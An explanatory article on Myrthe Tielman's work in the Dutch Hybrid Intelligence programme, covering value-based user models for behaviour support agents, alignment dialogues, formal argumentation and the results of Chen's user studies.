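# Myrthe Tielman's work on value-aligned AI in the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence programme

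## The Hybrid Intelligence programme and Tielman's part in it

Myrthe Tielman is an assistant professor in the Interactive Intelligence group at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). She works on AI systems that consider what people value, and on how far people should trust such systems. Since 2020 she has taken part in Hybrid Intelligence, a ten-year Dutch research programme on AI that works with people. Doctoral students under her supervision have studied how a support program and its user can talk through a mismatch, and how trust between people and machines can come to match trustworthiness.

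### From therapy software to human values

Tielman's background is in cognitive artificial intelligence, and her early projects concerned programs and robots that support people who are ill. The earliest she lists, from 2012 and 2013, was on a robot companion and teacher for children with diabetes. For her doctorate at TU Delft (2013–2017), she studied how a virtual coach could help and motivate patients with post-traumatic stress disorder to follow therapy at home, which is demanding. According to her TU Delft profile, *Myrthe Tielman*, she then worked for two years as a postdoctoral researcher on the formal representation of human norms and values, and became assistant professor in 2019.

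In this work, a value is something that a person or group considers important in life, such as health, comfort or friendship. Representing a value formally means writing it in a form that a program can compute with, for instance as a link between an activity and the values it serves. This is useful for a behaviour support agent, which is software that helps people reach a goal for their own behaviour, such as exercising more. Given only that goal, the software has no basis for choosing a gym visit over a walk with friends. *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026), a doctoral thesis that Tielman co-supervised, describes a prototype meant to make this choice using stored information about the user's preferences, schedule and motivations.

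Agent and user are in alignment when the agent's support fits what the user needs or wants. A reminder to go running that arrives while the user is looking after a sick child is an example of misalignment. In AI safety, the word usually has a broader meaning, that AI systems act on human values and intentions in general, including systems far more capable than an exercise coach. Both senses concern values, and Chen discusses the wider literature, but success with the coach is at best weak evidence about the broader problem.

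In her research statement, on the same TU Delft page, Tielman asks "how we can help AI systems understand people better". This includes understanding people's values, how much they trust a system and whether they understand it. She wants AI assistants to inspire appropriate trust, meaning trust that is neither more nor less than the system deserves. She also wants them to take values into account, be able to explain their decisions, and understand what the people they support need and can do. Her methods come from human-machine interaction, formal modelling and knowledge-based AI, in which a program reasons over explicitly written facts and rules.

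### What a gravitation grant pays for

Hybrid Intelligence has a ten-year "gravitation" grant (*zwaartekracht* in Dutch), a form of funding for large consortia of researchers. The Ministry of Education, Culture and Science supplies the money and the Dutch Research Council (NWO) awards it, according to TU Delft's *EEMCS active in three new Gravitation programmes* (2019). Delta, a TU Delft news outlet, reported that NWO received 34 applications in this round and awarded six grants, each worth between 17.4 and 20.3 million euros.

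The University of Groningen (2019) announced the Hybrid Intelligence award on 30 August 2019 and gave its value as 19.0 million euros. Other accounts, such as Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched*, give 20 million, apparently by rounding up. The University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence* dates the project from 2019 to 2029, while Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre* has it starting in 2020, probably because Twente counts from the award and Leiden from the first full year of work.

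Six universities founded the consortium: VU Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. More recent descriptions, including TNO's *Time setter story* (2026), list seven because they count Twente, which joined as an associate partner in 2021. Twente matters to Tielman's work because two of the four supervisors of Chen's thesis, Dirk Heylen and Birna van Riemsdijk, are based there.

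About five years into the programme, its leader, van Harmelen, counted 50 faculty members in the slide set *Hybrid Intelligence*. The first cohort (2020–2023) had 30 doctoral students and postdocs, the second had 20, and another 25 were about to start. Tielman is therefore one of many participants, and her students' results are a small part of the programme's output.

### Four aims

VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence* defines the programme's subject as combining human and machine intelligence, and divides the research into four lines: collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable (CARE). These terms are broad, but the programme's applications help clarify them.

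Collaboration requires agents and people to work together with an awareness of each other's strengths and limits. Van Harmelen's example is a robotic microscope at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, with a movable arm, voice recognition and instrument tracking. The plastic surgeon Dalibor Vasilic was delighted with it in 2020, but two years later, after using it, he complained to van Harmelen that it "doesn't know what my plan is". To count as a collaborator, the microscope would need a model of the operation and of the surgeon's next step, so that it could position the camera before anyone asks.

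Adaptive systems have to cope with changing circumstances and teams. One difficulty is that novelty wears off. Van Harmelen presents an experiment in which 46 children aged eight to ten had five fifteen-minute conversations with a robot over two months, to test whether personalisation helps keep them engaged. Such a robot has to adjust to each child and keep adjusting, which would not be necessary in a one-afternoon demonstration.

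As part of its work on responsibility, the programme aims to address ethical and legal concerns in the design and operation of a system from the start. Utrecht University's *PhD Position in Justifications in Human-AI Teams for Hybrid Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes a doctoral project to build agents that learn a team's norms through interaction, use them in decisions, and give or request justifications for what a team member did. Suppose a care team has a rule that nobody changes a patient's plan without telling the nurse. The agent would have to learn the rule, follow it even if nobody had programmed it in, and be able to show that it had followed it.

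Finally, explanation is supposed to go both ways, with people and agents each able to make clear what is happening and what they want to achieve. In VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*, an interview at the halfway point of the grant, van Harmelen describes a system for people with diabetes. Most existing apps only try to change the patient's behaviour. This one would also carry information between patient, doctor, nurse and pharmacist without adding to anyone's workload, for example by putting a clinician's advice in terms the patient can follow.

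### Participant and supervisor

Van Harmelen, a computer scientist at VU Amsterdam, was the main applicant for the grant and leads the programme. Groningen's announcement lists five co-applicants, including Catholijn Jonker of TU Delft. Jonker reports in *Research Projects & Programmes* that she is a co-principal investigator and sits on the executive board. Tielman, who had only become an assistant professor that year, is not listed as an applicant. Her own project list includes Hybrid Intelligence from 2020 but mentions no leadership role.

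Tielman's part in the programme has mostly been supervision. In the Dutch system, a doctoral candidate has one or more promotors, who are formally responsible for the thesis, and often a copromotor, who is a formally appointed co-supervisor. Tielman was copromotor of Chen's thesis, on conversations that elicit a user's reasons for not doing what they had planned. She was also copromotor for Mehrotra, who thanks her as daily supervisor in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2024). Centeio Jorge's *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) covers trust in the other direction, namely how a machine might estimate whether it can rely on a person. Verhagen's *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) covers what agents should disclose and explain to human teammates, with firefighting as the main application.

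The table gives the funding of these four projects as far as the candidates state it in their front matter and acknowledgements.

| Thesis | Defence | Funding or affiliation stated |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra, on appropriate trust | 6 September 2024 | No funder; thanks the Hybrid Intelligence consortium |
| Chen, on alignment dialogues | 9 March 2026 | Hybrid Intelligence Gravitation Programme, supported by NWO (project 024.004.022) |
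| Centeio Jorge, on artificial trust | 1 April 2026 | No funder; places the PhD in the AI*MAN lab |
| Verhagen, on transparent agents | 2 April 2026 | No funder |

Only Chen's project has a written statement of programme funding. Mehrotra's was very probably close to the programme, since the summary links the topic to hybrid intelligence and the acknowledgements describe the consortium as an integral part of Mehrotra's academic life. Centeio Jorge's project belongs to AI*MAN, a separate laboratory within the Delft AI Initiative that combines control theory from aerospace engineering with knowledge-based AI. Tielman and Anahita Jamshidnejad have led the lab since 2020. Verhagen's project appears to belong there too. Verhagen does not name the lab, but recalls starting on the same project as Centeio Jorge, on the same day, and describes its subject in nearly the words of the lab's title, "Transparent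 & Traceable AI".

The people and ideas still overlap a good deal. Jonker, a leader of the programme, was also a promotor of three of the four theses. But Tielman's publications on trust can't all be credited to Hybrid Intelligence. She was also copromotor of a thesis on another subject, Al Owayyed's *Interactive Simulation-Based Learning Tools for Training Children’s Helpline Counsellors* (2026), in which values are again central. Al Owayyed, Tielman and colleagues built a simulated child whose behaviour follows from the values in its model, so that trainee counsellors can practise recognising those values.

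Tielman was also programme chair of the first conference on Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence in 2022, which van Harmelen's team set up in Amsterdam and which was later held in Munich and Malmö. She is co-supervisor, alongside Davide Dell'Anna, for the doctoral post on team norms at Utrecht, which was advertised in April 2025 as part of the programme.

Tielman has also worked on the field's vocabulary. Researchers in the field come from computer science, psychology, design and law, and several groups had tried separately to define its core terms. An international workshop tried to merge these efforts. Maaike de Boer of the research organisation TNO, Tielman and others present what they call initial results in a 2026 conference poster, whose abstract appears in *M.L. Tielman*, TU Delft's list of her publications. They sort the terms under actors and teams, processes and tasks, and methods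 and metrics. The work is modest, but two groups that mean different things by "team" or "trust" cannot compare their experiments. Tielman was also first author of another 2026 paper that attempts something similar for trust in human-AI teams.

### Whose view is whose

The best-known description of Hybrid Intelligence is "expanding human intellect instead of replacing it". This is the programme's standard text, and VU Amsterdam, Leiden, Twente and Jonker all use the same words. It also appears on Tielman's project list, but the wording is the programme's rather than hers. She evidently does not object to it, but in her own research statement she writes about assistants that understand and support people and does not discuss replacement.

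Van Harmelen argues against replacing people with AI. The slides contrast "the classical automation perspective" with augmentation and quote three predictions. In 2015 Elon Musk expected fully autonomous cars in about three years. In 2016 Andrew Ng thought a specialised radiologist might be in more danger from machines than the radiologist's own assistant. Geoffrey Hinton, quoted from 2017, expected deep learning to do better than radiologists within five years. Musk's and Hinton's dates passed without the predicted change. This is a good argument against confident timetables but a much weaker one against automation itself, because the predicted changes could still happen later.

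The claim that alignment comes about through interaction comes instead from papers that Tielman co-wrote, mainly *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023), which proposes that a support agent and its user reach alignment by talking to each other. Chen later treats alignment as an understanding of the user that both sides build and keep revising. The programme's text already contained an early form of this idea, since it requires people and agents to "negotiate and align goals, intentions and implications of actions". Chen, Tielman and their co-authors added a specific mechanism and user studies of it.

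### The founding premise in late 2026

The programme also had a technical argument for collaboration, which was that people would supply what AI lacked. VU Amsterdam described AI as better than people at many pattern recognition and machine learning tasks, but said it fell short on general world knowledge, common-sense reasoning and the four CARE abilities.

By December 2026 the part about knowledge and common sense no longer describes the best systems. General-purpose language models know a great deal about the world, handle everyday reasoning, and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer. In the halfway interview, van Harmelen said that AI could review literature and analyse data but could not yet formulate new hypotheses or design experiments, though perhaps that would come. That assessment is also out of date. AI systems have since settled famous open problems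 in mathematics and carry out a growing part of the research at the companies that build them.

This weakens the argument from complementary strengths, at least in its original form. If the reason to keep a person involved was the machine's weaknesses, that reason gets weaker as each one disappears. Other reasons for collaboration never depended on gaps in what machines know.

Some of the relevant information exists only in the user's own life. General knowledge does not include why she skipped Tuesday's run, or whether she now regards the goal as a mistake. A more capable system with access to her calendar and messages could guess quite well why she skipped the run, so the need for conversation may shrink. Whether she regards the goal as a mistake is harder to guess, because she may not have made up her mind until somebody asks.

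Responsibility is another concern that does not depend on the old premise. Verhagen found that people in simulated firefighting preferred more involvement in morally sensitive decisions to greater autonomy for the agent. Better common sense in the machine would not obviously change that preference. Trust does not depend on the old premise either. Mehrotra starts from the observation that too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. Misplaced trust does more harm as people hand over larger tasks.

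The change also affects Tielman's methods, and many of the student theses that TU Delft lists under her name already deal with language models and chatbots. An explicit model of the user, which lists goals and values as separate entries, was once useful partly because it gave software knowledge it could not get otherwise. A language model can now pick up much of that knowledge from ordinary conversation. The better reason to use an explicit model today is that users can read it and correct any entries that are wrong.

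## How an alignment dialogue works

An alignment dialogue is a conversation in which a support agent and its user try to reach, keep or restore alignment. Most of the conversation is about the user model, the agent's explicit record of the user's goals, values, habits and circumstances and how these relate to each other. The agent uses this record to work out its advice.

### Actions, values and context

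The basic form of the record predates Tielman's part in the programme. In *What should I do?*, Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2018) arrange a person's activities in a hierarchy, where smaller actions are parts of larger ones. Finding the car keys and taking sunglasses are both parts of preparing to drive, but only finding the keys is necessary. Each action has a number for every value it affects, positive if it promotes the value and negative if it demotes it.

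Context changes these numbers. In one of the paper's examples, an agent discourages a man with a bad back from carrying an umbrella. Taking the umbrella scores −1 for health, but rain adds 3, so on a wet day it scores +2.

The agent derives norms from the scores. In this work, norms are personal rules for one user's behaviour. A necessary part of an activity is always an obligation. For any other action, the agent adds up the scores. A positive total gives an obligation, zero gives a permission and a negative total gives a prohibition. The agent then repeats the sum for each circumstance and combination of circumstances, and stores an extra rule only where the result changes sign. When two rules conflict, the more specific one applies, so the model can contain both "do not take the umbrella" and "take the umbrella when it rains".

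Suppose that John plans to go running this evening, though he could also work out at home. His model contains two values, health and comfort.

| Action | Health | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, dry evening | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Run, rain | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| Home workout, any weather | +1 | 0 | +1 |

On a dry evening, running has the highest total score, so the agent sends John a reminder. Rain lowers the comfort score by 3, which produces a rule against running and makes the home workout the better option. But if the model doesn't link rain to comfort, the agent will tell John to run in the rain, and he will probably ignore the advice. An alignment dialogue is meant to find that missing link.

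The arithmetic depends on putting health and comfort on one scale, which Tielman and her co-authors acknowledge is a substantial assumption. They also leave out how much each value matters to the individual, and suggest a weighted sum as a simple extension. For example, if health counted three times as much as comfort for John, the run in the rain would score 5 and the home workout 3, and the reminder would have been right. Few people could state such weights, so an agent would have to work them out from what users say about particular situations.

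### From the first conversation to an updated model

Chen describes the use of such an agent as a cycle. In a first conversation, the agent asks about the user's goals, values and circumstances, and builds an initial model. It then gives support based on that model until something suggests a mismatch, such as a skipped run or a complaint. The agent and user then discuss it, and the agent updates the model and resumes its support.

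Either the user or the agent can start the dialogue. In the scheme Chen and colleagues propose, the agent may raise something the user did or failed to do, or check in periodically. The two then usually discuss the support itself. They might move a planned run to tomorrow, replace it or cancel it, or the agent might try to persuade the user to go. This may be enough, but if the same problem is likely to come back, the agent can move on to discussing the user model, asking why the user behaved that way and what matters to them.

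What the agent learns depends on how far it pursues its questions. Chen's study materials include two scripts in which a user named John does not want to run in the rain. In one, the agent asks only about conditions. It learns that rain rules out running and then cycling, which John sums up as "no outdoor basically". In the other, the agent keeps asking why until John explains that getting wet is uncomfortable, and then asks whether comfort is more important than his health. John rejects the choice because indoor exercise gives him both.

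The shorter script produces a rule about rain and outdoor sports. The longer one connects rain to comfort, which could help the agent in a heatwave too. It also shows the danger of drawing conclusions too early, since an agent that ranked comfort above health after one skipped run would have stored a ranking that John denies. However, the longer conversation is more intrusive, and people often reacted badly to questions of this kind.

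In another script, John is too tired to exercise. The agent offers to move the run, then asks whether this is a one-time exception or whether it should stop suggesting exercise whenever he is tired. It has to ask because it can't tell which is the case from a single day.

### Three kinds of alignment

Chen and colleagues distinguish three pairs of things that can match or fail to match:

- the agent's support and what the user needs or wants;
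- the agent's user model and the user's self-model, meaning how users understand their own needs and wants;
- the user's actual behaviour and the behaviour the user desires.

An alignment dialogue aims to provide suitable support through an accurate user model. A gap between the user's actual and desired behaviour may be a sign that something is wrong. The agent can observe some behaviour but not the user's self-model or desires, so it relies on the user to describe them.

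An agent's support can also be right for the wrong reason. In one of the scenarios, the agent advises John to cycle to work for his health. He does cycle, but because it is better for the environment than driving. When a new bus stop opens in front of his house, he starts taking the bus, which is nearly as green and more convenient. Until then, the advice had matched his behaviour, so nobody could have noticed that the agent's model had the wrong reason for it.

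In this account, a mismatch can occur because the agent's reasoning is faulty, the user model was wrong from the start, or something changed later. The change can be in the context, such as the weather or a birthday party; in the user's internal state, such as stress or fatigue; or in the desired behaviour, as when John gets bored with a fixed schedule and wants to add swimming.

These categories overlap more than the scheme suggests. If it rains and the model has no entry for rain, one could say that the context changed or that the model was incomplete from the start. The distinction hardly matters to the user, because either way the remedy is to add an entry. John can supply a missing fact, but he can't repair a program that draws the wrong conclusion from correct facts. An agent that treated every mismatch as a gap in its knowledge of John would keep adding entries about him to compensate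 for its own faulty reasoning.

### The prototype

Chen and seven colleagues built a five-part prototype for people with type 2 diabetes and demonstrated it at a conference in 2024. Tielman did not co-write the papers about it.

The user talks to a dialogue component that follows rules written in advance. An extraction component then turns the user's answers into triples of subject, relation and object. For example, when a user called Pedro says "I love walking", it produces Pedro–like–walking. These triples go into a user knowledge graph, a network that links people, activities and values by their relations. The graph also contains Pedro's blood sugar and weight, his doctor's recommendations, his appointments and the people who support him. A separate medical graph contains general knowledge about diabetes, including which treatments suit which kinds of patient.

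The fifth part, the reasoner, first compares Pedro's health data with the medical graph to choose a type of intervention, such as more physical activity. It then uses his preferences, values and circumstances to choose an action of that type, such as going to the gym or walking with friends. The design also lets the reasoner request more information, or withhold a recommendation when the facts are insufficient or conflict.

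Visitors could talk to the prototype and watch the graphs change as they spoke. This shows that the parts can work together, which was the aim. The team left tests with a wide range of user profiles to future work, so it is not yet known whether the prototype gives better advice than an ordinary exercise app.

### When the facts conflict

After months of conversations, a user graph will contain contradictions. For example, Pedro wants to eat healthily but also wants fast food tonight. The 2018 method would settle this by addition, which gives Pedro an answer but no explanation he could dispute. Ho, de Boer and three colleagues, including Tielman herself, make this criticism in *Abstract Argumentation for Hybrid Intelligence Scenarios* and suggest formal argumentation as a better way to handle conflicts.

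The theory comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung and uses only a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. A group of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. A group defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A conflict-free group that defends all its members is admissible, which roughly means that someone could hold this position and answer every objection to it.

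John's run can again serve as an illustration, this time with three arguments:

- A: John should run tonight, because he wants to be healthier.
- B: John should stay in, because it is raining and he hates getting wet.
- C: The rain will stop before he leaves, according to the forecast.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C is accepted and B is rejected. A is not admissible on its own, because it does not counter B's attack, but A and C together are. The agent can recommend the run and explain why the rain is no obstacle. If the forecast changes, C no longer holds, B is accepted again, and the agent has to withdraw the recommendation.

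Suppose C is gone and A and B attack each other, as a long-term goal and a present wish might. Then A and B are each admissible alone. In Dung's terms, both arguments are credulously accepted, since each belongs to at least one of the largest admissible groups, but neither is sceptically accepted, since neither belongs to all of them. The formalism has no way to break the tie unless someone adds preferences between arguments, so this would be a good moment for the agent to ask John.

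Ho and colleagues surveyed 21 projects in the Hybrid Intelligence programme and found conflicting information in 14. They judged that argumentation could model 10 of these, including a behaviour support application for healthy living. However, they favour the method themselves, and they did not test whether users understand or want explanations based on it.

Tielman seems to have contributed to this line of work only as a co-author. Ho and co-author Stefan Schlobach are at VU Amsterdam, and Tielman did not co-author their later paper, *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025). In it, they propose a more general method that also covers conflicts between more than two facts. For example, a run, a family dinner and a deadline can conflict in this way if any two fit into an evening but all three do not.

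### Asking people or watching them

People who read the scripts often wanted to know why the agent did not simply learn from their behaviour. In response, Chen and colleagues argue against inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from what they do. People use a support agent because they want to change their behaviour, but the program only has data on their past and present behaviour. If John spent his evenings on the sofa, the program might well infer that this was his goal, even though he wanted to change.

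The data also leave out people's reasons. John's cycling looked the same whether he did it for his health or for the environment, and only someone who knew the reason could have predicted that he would switch to the bus. Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how imperfectly they pursue it, even if one prefers the simplest explanation. Someone who skips a run may not care about health, or may care about it but be tired.

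Chen and colleagues add that users find data-driven systems hard to understand and correct, and that companies can use the same techniques to steer people for profit. The point about correction is good, but companies can also use dialogue to manipulate people, because someone who explains what makes them feel guilty tells a company more about how to influence them than a step count would.

The better-known data-driven methods are interactive too. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, person and machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the machine has to learn them as the two interact. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns from their judgments. Chen describes both methods as interactive, but elsewhere in the thesis cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning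 as an example of inferring preferences from behavioural data, which makes the contrast with dialogue too sharp.

Comparisons and explanations still give the system different information. The system learns from a comparison that John prefers the home workout to the run, but it learns from an explanation that he dislikes getting wet. John can later look up the entry about getting wet and change it.

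Chen calls dialogue an "alternative" to data-driven approaches in one place and "complementary" to them in another. "Complementary" fits the design better, because without some data on behaviour the agent would know that John had skipped his run only if he reported it. Chen and colleagues also suspect that users face a trade-off between privacy, effort and correct support. An agent that neither tracks people nor asks them questions will have trouble giving good advice, and people differ in whether they mind the tracking or the questions more.

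The view that alignment continues for as long as people use a system has support elsewhere. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, analysed 172 papers, 85 of them in full, and define value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. Chen's account is consistent with this but narrower, because Chen's agent serves one person, while the process in the review includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. Chen's process is also less two-way than the word "dialogue" suggests. The cycle has a step for updating the agent's model of the user but none for updating the user's picture of the agent, which Chen expects to improve implicitly. The review synthesises how researchers use the term, from a search that ended in November 2023, so it doesn't show whether continuing alignment works better than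 getting the values right in advance.

### What users want now and what they need later

In one example, John wants to stay in at six o'clock, although he needs exercise to reach his own goal. Chen and colleagues recognise this conflict as a moral question and do not try to settle it. They study how users want to talk about such conflicts, and leave the user and the system to work out the right support in conversation.

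This is reasonable for a first study, but it leaves the question open. At six o'clock John wants to stay in, so a dialogue at that moment is likely to favour that wish. The periodic check-ins in the scheme could help, because John could tell the agent in advance, on a quiet Sunday for example, how hard to push him on a rainy Tuesday.

In the ethical reflection at the end of the thesis, Chen notes that some users will want support for things that harm them, such as dangerous amounts of exercise or skipping medication against medical advice. The agent could then refuse, gently redirect the user or bring in a human expert, but to do any of these it must recognise where the limits are. But what counts as healthy also depends on values. Someone may reject a weight-loss goal because it harms them psychologically, and Chen argues that support may then mean helping this person defend their position.

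Both points are right, but they conflict. An agent needs some way to tell a harmful wish from a legitimate refusal, and Chen does not offer a test. The prototype offers a partial answer, because its reasoner chooses the type of intervention on medical grounds before it considers the user's values. Pedro's values can lead it to suggest a walk with friends instead of the gym, but there is no obvious way for them to lead it to leave him alone for a month.

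### What language models change

The prototype's dialogue follows rules, partly because Chen's project began before large language models were in wide use. Chen accepts that a language model could run the conversation, but warns that such models are hard to steer, opaque and sometimes inconsistent. The case for scripted dialogue has since weakened, because current models can hold this kind of conversation without a script and turn free-form answers into triples. They can also reduce the user's effort by guessing an answer, for instance that the rain was the problem, and asking the user to confirm it. But a tired user may agree to any plausible guess, and the record would then fill up with the agent's reasons instead of the user's.

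A sensible design would use a language model for the conversation and keep the graph and the reasoner for the advice. The recommendation would then still follow from entries that the user can inspect. If the language model also generated the advice, its explanation might not match what produced the recommendation, and correcting an entry might not reliably change the advice. The drawback of keeping the graph is that it loses nuance. If someone says that running has felt like a duty ever since their father fell ill, a triple can capture little of that.

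In the conclusion of the thesis, Chen asks how to determine when the agent has learned enough to stop asking questions. Better language models also do not settle this. A script eventually ends, but a language model can always generate another question, and each one takes some of the user's time and patience.

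## What user studies of alignment dialogues found

Chen's thesis contains four studies with participants, all co-authored by Tielman. Two focus groups and an online experiment looked at the conversation between agent and user. A session with healthcare specialists and a second experiment then looked at passing on the content of such conversations to a doctor or coach.

### Reactions to being asked about values

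Chen first studied what people like and dislike in an alignment dialogue. The researchers recruited thirteen adults through their own networks and social media, and the participants met online in groups of seven and six. They read the scripts about John and imagined being him, though he is a 55-year-old salesman with high blood pressure and they were 26 on average.

The six scenarios covered rain, tiredness, a birthday party, a boring exercise schedule, the new bus stop and an agent that Chen had deliberately made pushy. The scripts varied in how deeply the agent asked about reasons, how it reacted to a lapse and who started the conversation.

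Most participants disliked the scripts in which the agent kept probing. Some understood why it did so but still objected. One said the agent "tries to learn you" so it can do better next time, but that this was not user-friendly.

Participants reacted badly when the agent mentioned a value, even in remarks meant to be supportive. In one script, John announces pizza, cake and beer for his birthday, and the agent replies that it knows enjoyment is also important to him. Participants found such remarks sarcastic or passive-aggressive. Another participant felt guilty in response to the question of whether comfort was more important than health.

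However, participants preferred an agent that offered an alternative, such as moving the run to tomorrow, to one that just accepted the lapse. They also found it "weird" when the agent asked whether the lapse was a one-time exception, which is awkward because the method depends on that question.

Chen suggests that participants may have disliked the value questions because they were too abstract, too unfamiliar, too personal too soon or badly timed, or because they sounded like a demand for justification. The study cannot separate these explanations, and the wording of the scripts is another possible one. Asking John whether comfort matters more than his health is close to an accusation, and participants might have disliked a gentler question less. They were also reading someone else's conversation. The focus groups are therefore good evidence that this kind of phrasing annoys people, but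 weaker evidence that people object to discussing their values at all.

### Three ways to ask for a reason

In the next study, *Why don't you do what you said you would?* (Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2025), 234 people talked to a working chatbot about their own goals. The participants came from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, and more than four-fifths were under 35. Each named a health goal and three situations in which it would be hard to keep. The chatbot picked one of these situations at random and asked about it in one of three ways, with 75 to 80 people in each group.

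The repeated why-questions came from laddering interviews, in which an interviewer keeps asking why to move from concrete reasons to the values behind them. The focused questions covered social aspects, circumstances and values separately, with a definition of each. The multiple-choice version used the same three questions but offered lists of answers.

| Step | Why-questions | Focused questions | Multiple-choice options |
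|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What particular factors related to the situation influence your choice?" | "What social aspects in this situation contribute to your choice?" | Role, hierarchy, closeness, formality and others |
| 2 | "Why is it important to you?" | "What contextual aspects in this situation contribute to your choice?" | Travel time, weather, timing, earlier behaviour |
| 3 | "What feeling does it give you?" | "What personal values contribute to your choice in this situation?" | Nine values, such as security, self-respect and fun |
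| 4 | "Why is that?" | None | None |

The list of nine values, a standard one from consumer research, contains neither health nor comfort, so John could not have used it to explain why he stayed out of the rain.

At the end, the chatbot showed participants a recap assembled from their answers. They rated its accuracy and completeness, their experience of the conversation, and how much shame, guilt and pride they felt. "Authentic" pride is the kind that goes with a sense of accomplishment.

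| Average rating | Why-questions | Focused questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the recap (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Accuracy of the recap (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Dialogue experience (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Authentic pride (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Guilt (1–5) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| Shame (1–5) | 2.66 | 2.45 | 2.42 |

Compared with focused questions, multiple choice produced significantly less complete recaps, while why-questions led to significantly less authentic pride and a significantly worse dialogue experience. Neither format differed significantly from focused questions in accuracy, shame or guilt.

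In the conclusion of this chapter, Chen writes that the open-ended why-questions also reduced completeness, but the regression table does not support this. The difference between why-questions and focused questions is −0.02 points (p = 0.89), and completeness dropped with multiple choice instead. The averages show the same pattern, so the sentence in the conclusion is probably a slip.

The result for dialogue experience depends on education. Among people with a university degree, why-questions scored 4.02 and focused questions 4.42. Among people whose highest qualification was from high school, why-questions scored higher, at 4.43 compared with 4.25 for focused questions. Only 17 people in this group received the why-questions, so the reversal may not be reliable, but the evidence that people dislike why-questions comes from graduates.

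After the focus groups, Chen predicted that why-questions would cause more shame and guilt. The experiment did not find this, possibly because the chatbot only asked questions, whereas the agent in the scripts commented on John's choices and weighed his comfort against his health. The best predictor of both emotions was how prone to shame participants were, as measured by a questionnaire beforehand.

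But the experiment doesn't rule out the effect either. Guilt was highest after why-questions and lowest after multiple choice, so a small increase could have gone undetected. The researchers measured these emotions only after the conversation. Participants were also describing lapses they expected, to a chatbot they would never use again, and someone who has just skipped a third run in a week may feel differently.

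Chen interprets the results as showing that open questions let people explain themselves but take effort, while multiple choice is easy to answer but leaves things out. On these ratings, though, the focused questions avoided this trade-off, doing as well as why-questions on completeness and about as well as multiple choice on experience. The differences were also small, at most 0.4 points on any scale. Chen sensibly suggests combining a list of options with free text, but the experiment did not include that combination.

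### How often a new value came up

The researchers coded the typed answers to see what the agent had learned, because a participant can find the recap complete even if the agent has learned nothing about their values. They first marked whether an answer contained anything the person had not already said in the conversation, then whether this new information concerned social aspects, circumstances or values. Multiplying the share of answers with new information by the share of those that concerned values gives the proportion of all answers that contained new information about values.

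| Question | Answers with new information | Of these, about values | All answers with new information about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why-questions, step 1 (factors) | 83% | 3% | 2% |
| Why-questions, step 2 (importance) | 62% | 23% | 14% |
| Why-questions, step 3 (feeling) | 79% | 3% | 2% |
| Why-questions, step 4 (why is that) | 27% | 29% | 8% |
| Focused questions, step 3 (values) | 51% | 30% | 15% |

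When participants were asked directly about their values and given a definition of the word, about 15% of answers contained new information about their values. "Why is it important to you?" did almost as well without mentioning values. The four why-questions together produced about 27 such answers per 100 conversations, so at most about 27% of these participants revealed a new value.

Chen concludes that specific questions are better at getting the information they target. This is clearly true of social aspects, which came up as new information in 39% of answers to the focused question and 5% of answers to the first why-question. For values, the focused question had almost no advantage.

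The 15% probably understates how many people said something about their values. The coders did not count a value as new if someone had already mentioned it, and they had separate categories for preferences, norms, beliefs and outcomes, which often have values behind them. One participant wanted to be able to "take care of my beloved ones", which expresses a value. Another's reason for missing a workout was that they expected to "go to jail for negligence", which reveals little about what they care about.

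Even so, this is a poor result for a method meant partly to learn values, since most of these conversations would have added no new values to the user model. Asking more why-questions would not help much, because only 27% of answers to the fourth one contained anything new.

An agent could instead infer the value from the consequences people describe and ask them to confirm it. The focus groups disliked something similar, so the wording would matter a great deal. In many cases the agent could also do without the value, since a simple rule about rain is enough to prevent the next bad reminder. None of the studies measured how often an agent needs the value behind such a rule.

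Chen also looked at which topics led to values. When people's first answer was about norms or obligations, 40% of the next topics were values, compared with 43% after social aspects. Chen therefore suggests starting with practical obstacles and moving through preferences and consequences towards values. The evidence for this order is weak, because the chatbot's next question was always "Why is it important to you?", which prompts people to name a value whatever they said before, and because very few first answers mentioned social aspects.

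Some of the trouble came from the fixed script. About 15% of responses to the why-questions explained why the person had chosen the goal, when the question was meant to find out why they might not keep to it. The "it" in the second question could mean either. A human interviewer would notice the misunderstanding and rephrase the question, and a current language model could too. The low yield may therefore be due more to this script than to asking people about their reasons. Multiple choice did not prevent confusion either. One participant, who was too sick to go to the gym, selected "contact frequency" as a factor. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2025) have released the responses in *Data underlying the publication*, so other researchers can recode them with different categories.

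### An agent between patient and doctor

In the third study, Chen and four co-authors discussed another use for the answers with five specialists. A support agent could ask people with type 2 diabetes why they had not kept to their plans and pass a summary to their doctor or nurse before the next appointment. Four of the specialists were senior scientists in personalised health, two of whom also worked part-time in healthcare, and the fifth was a researcher who applied machine learning to health data.

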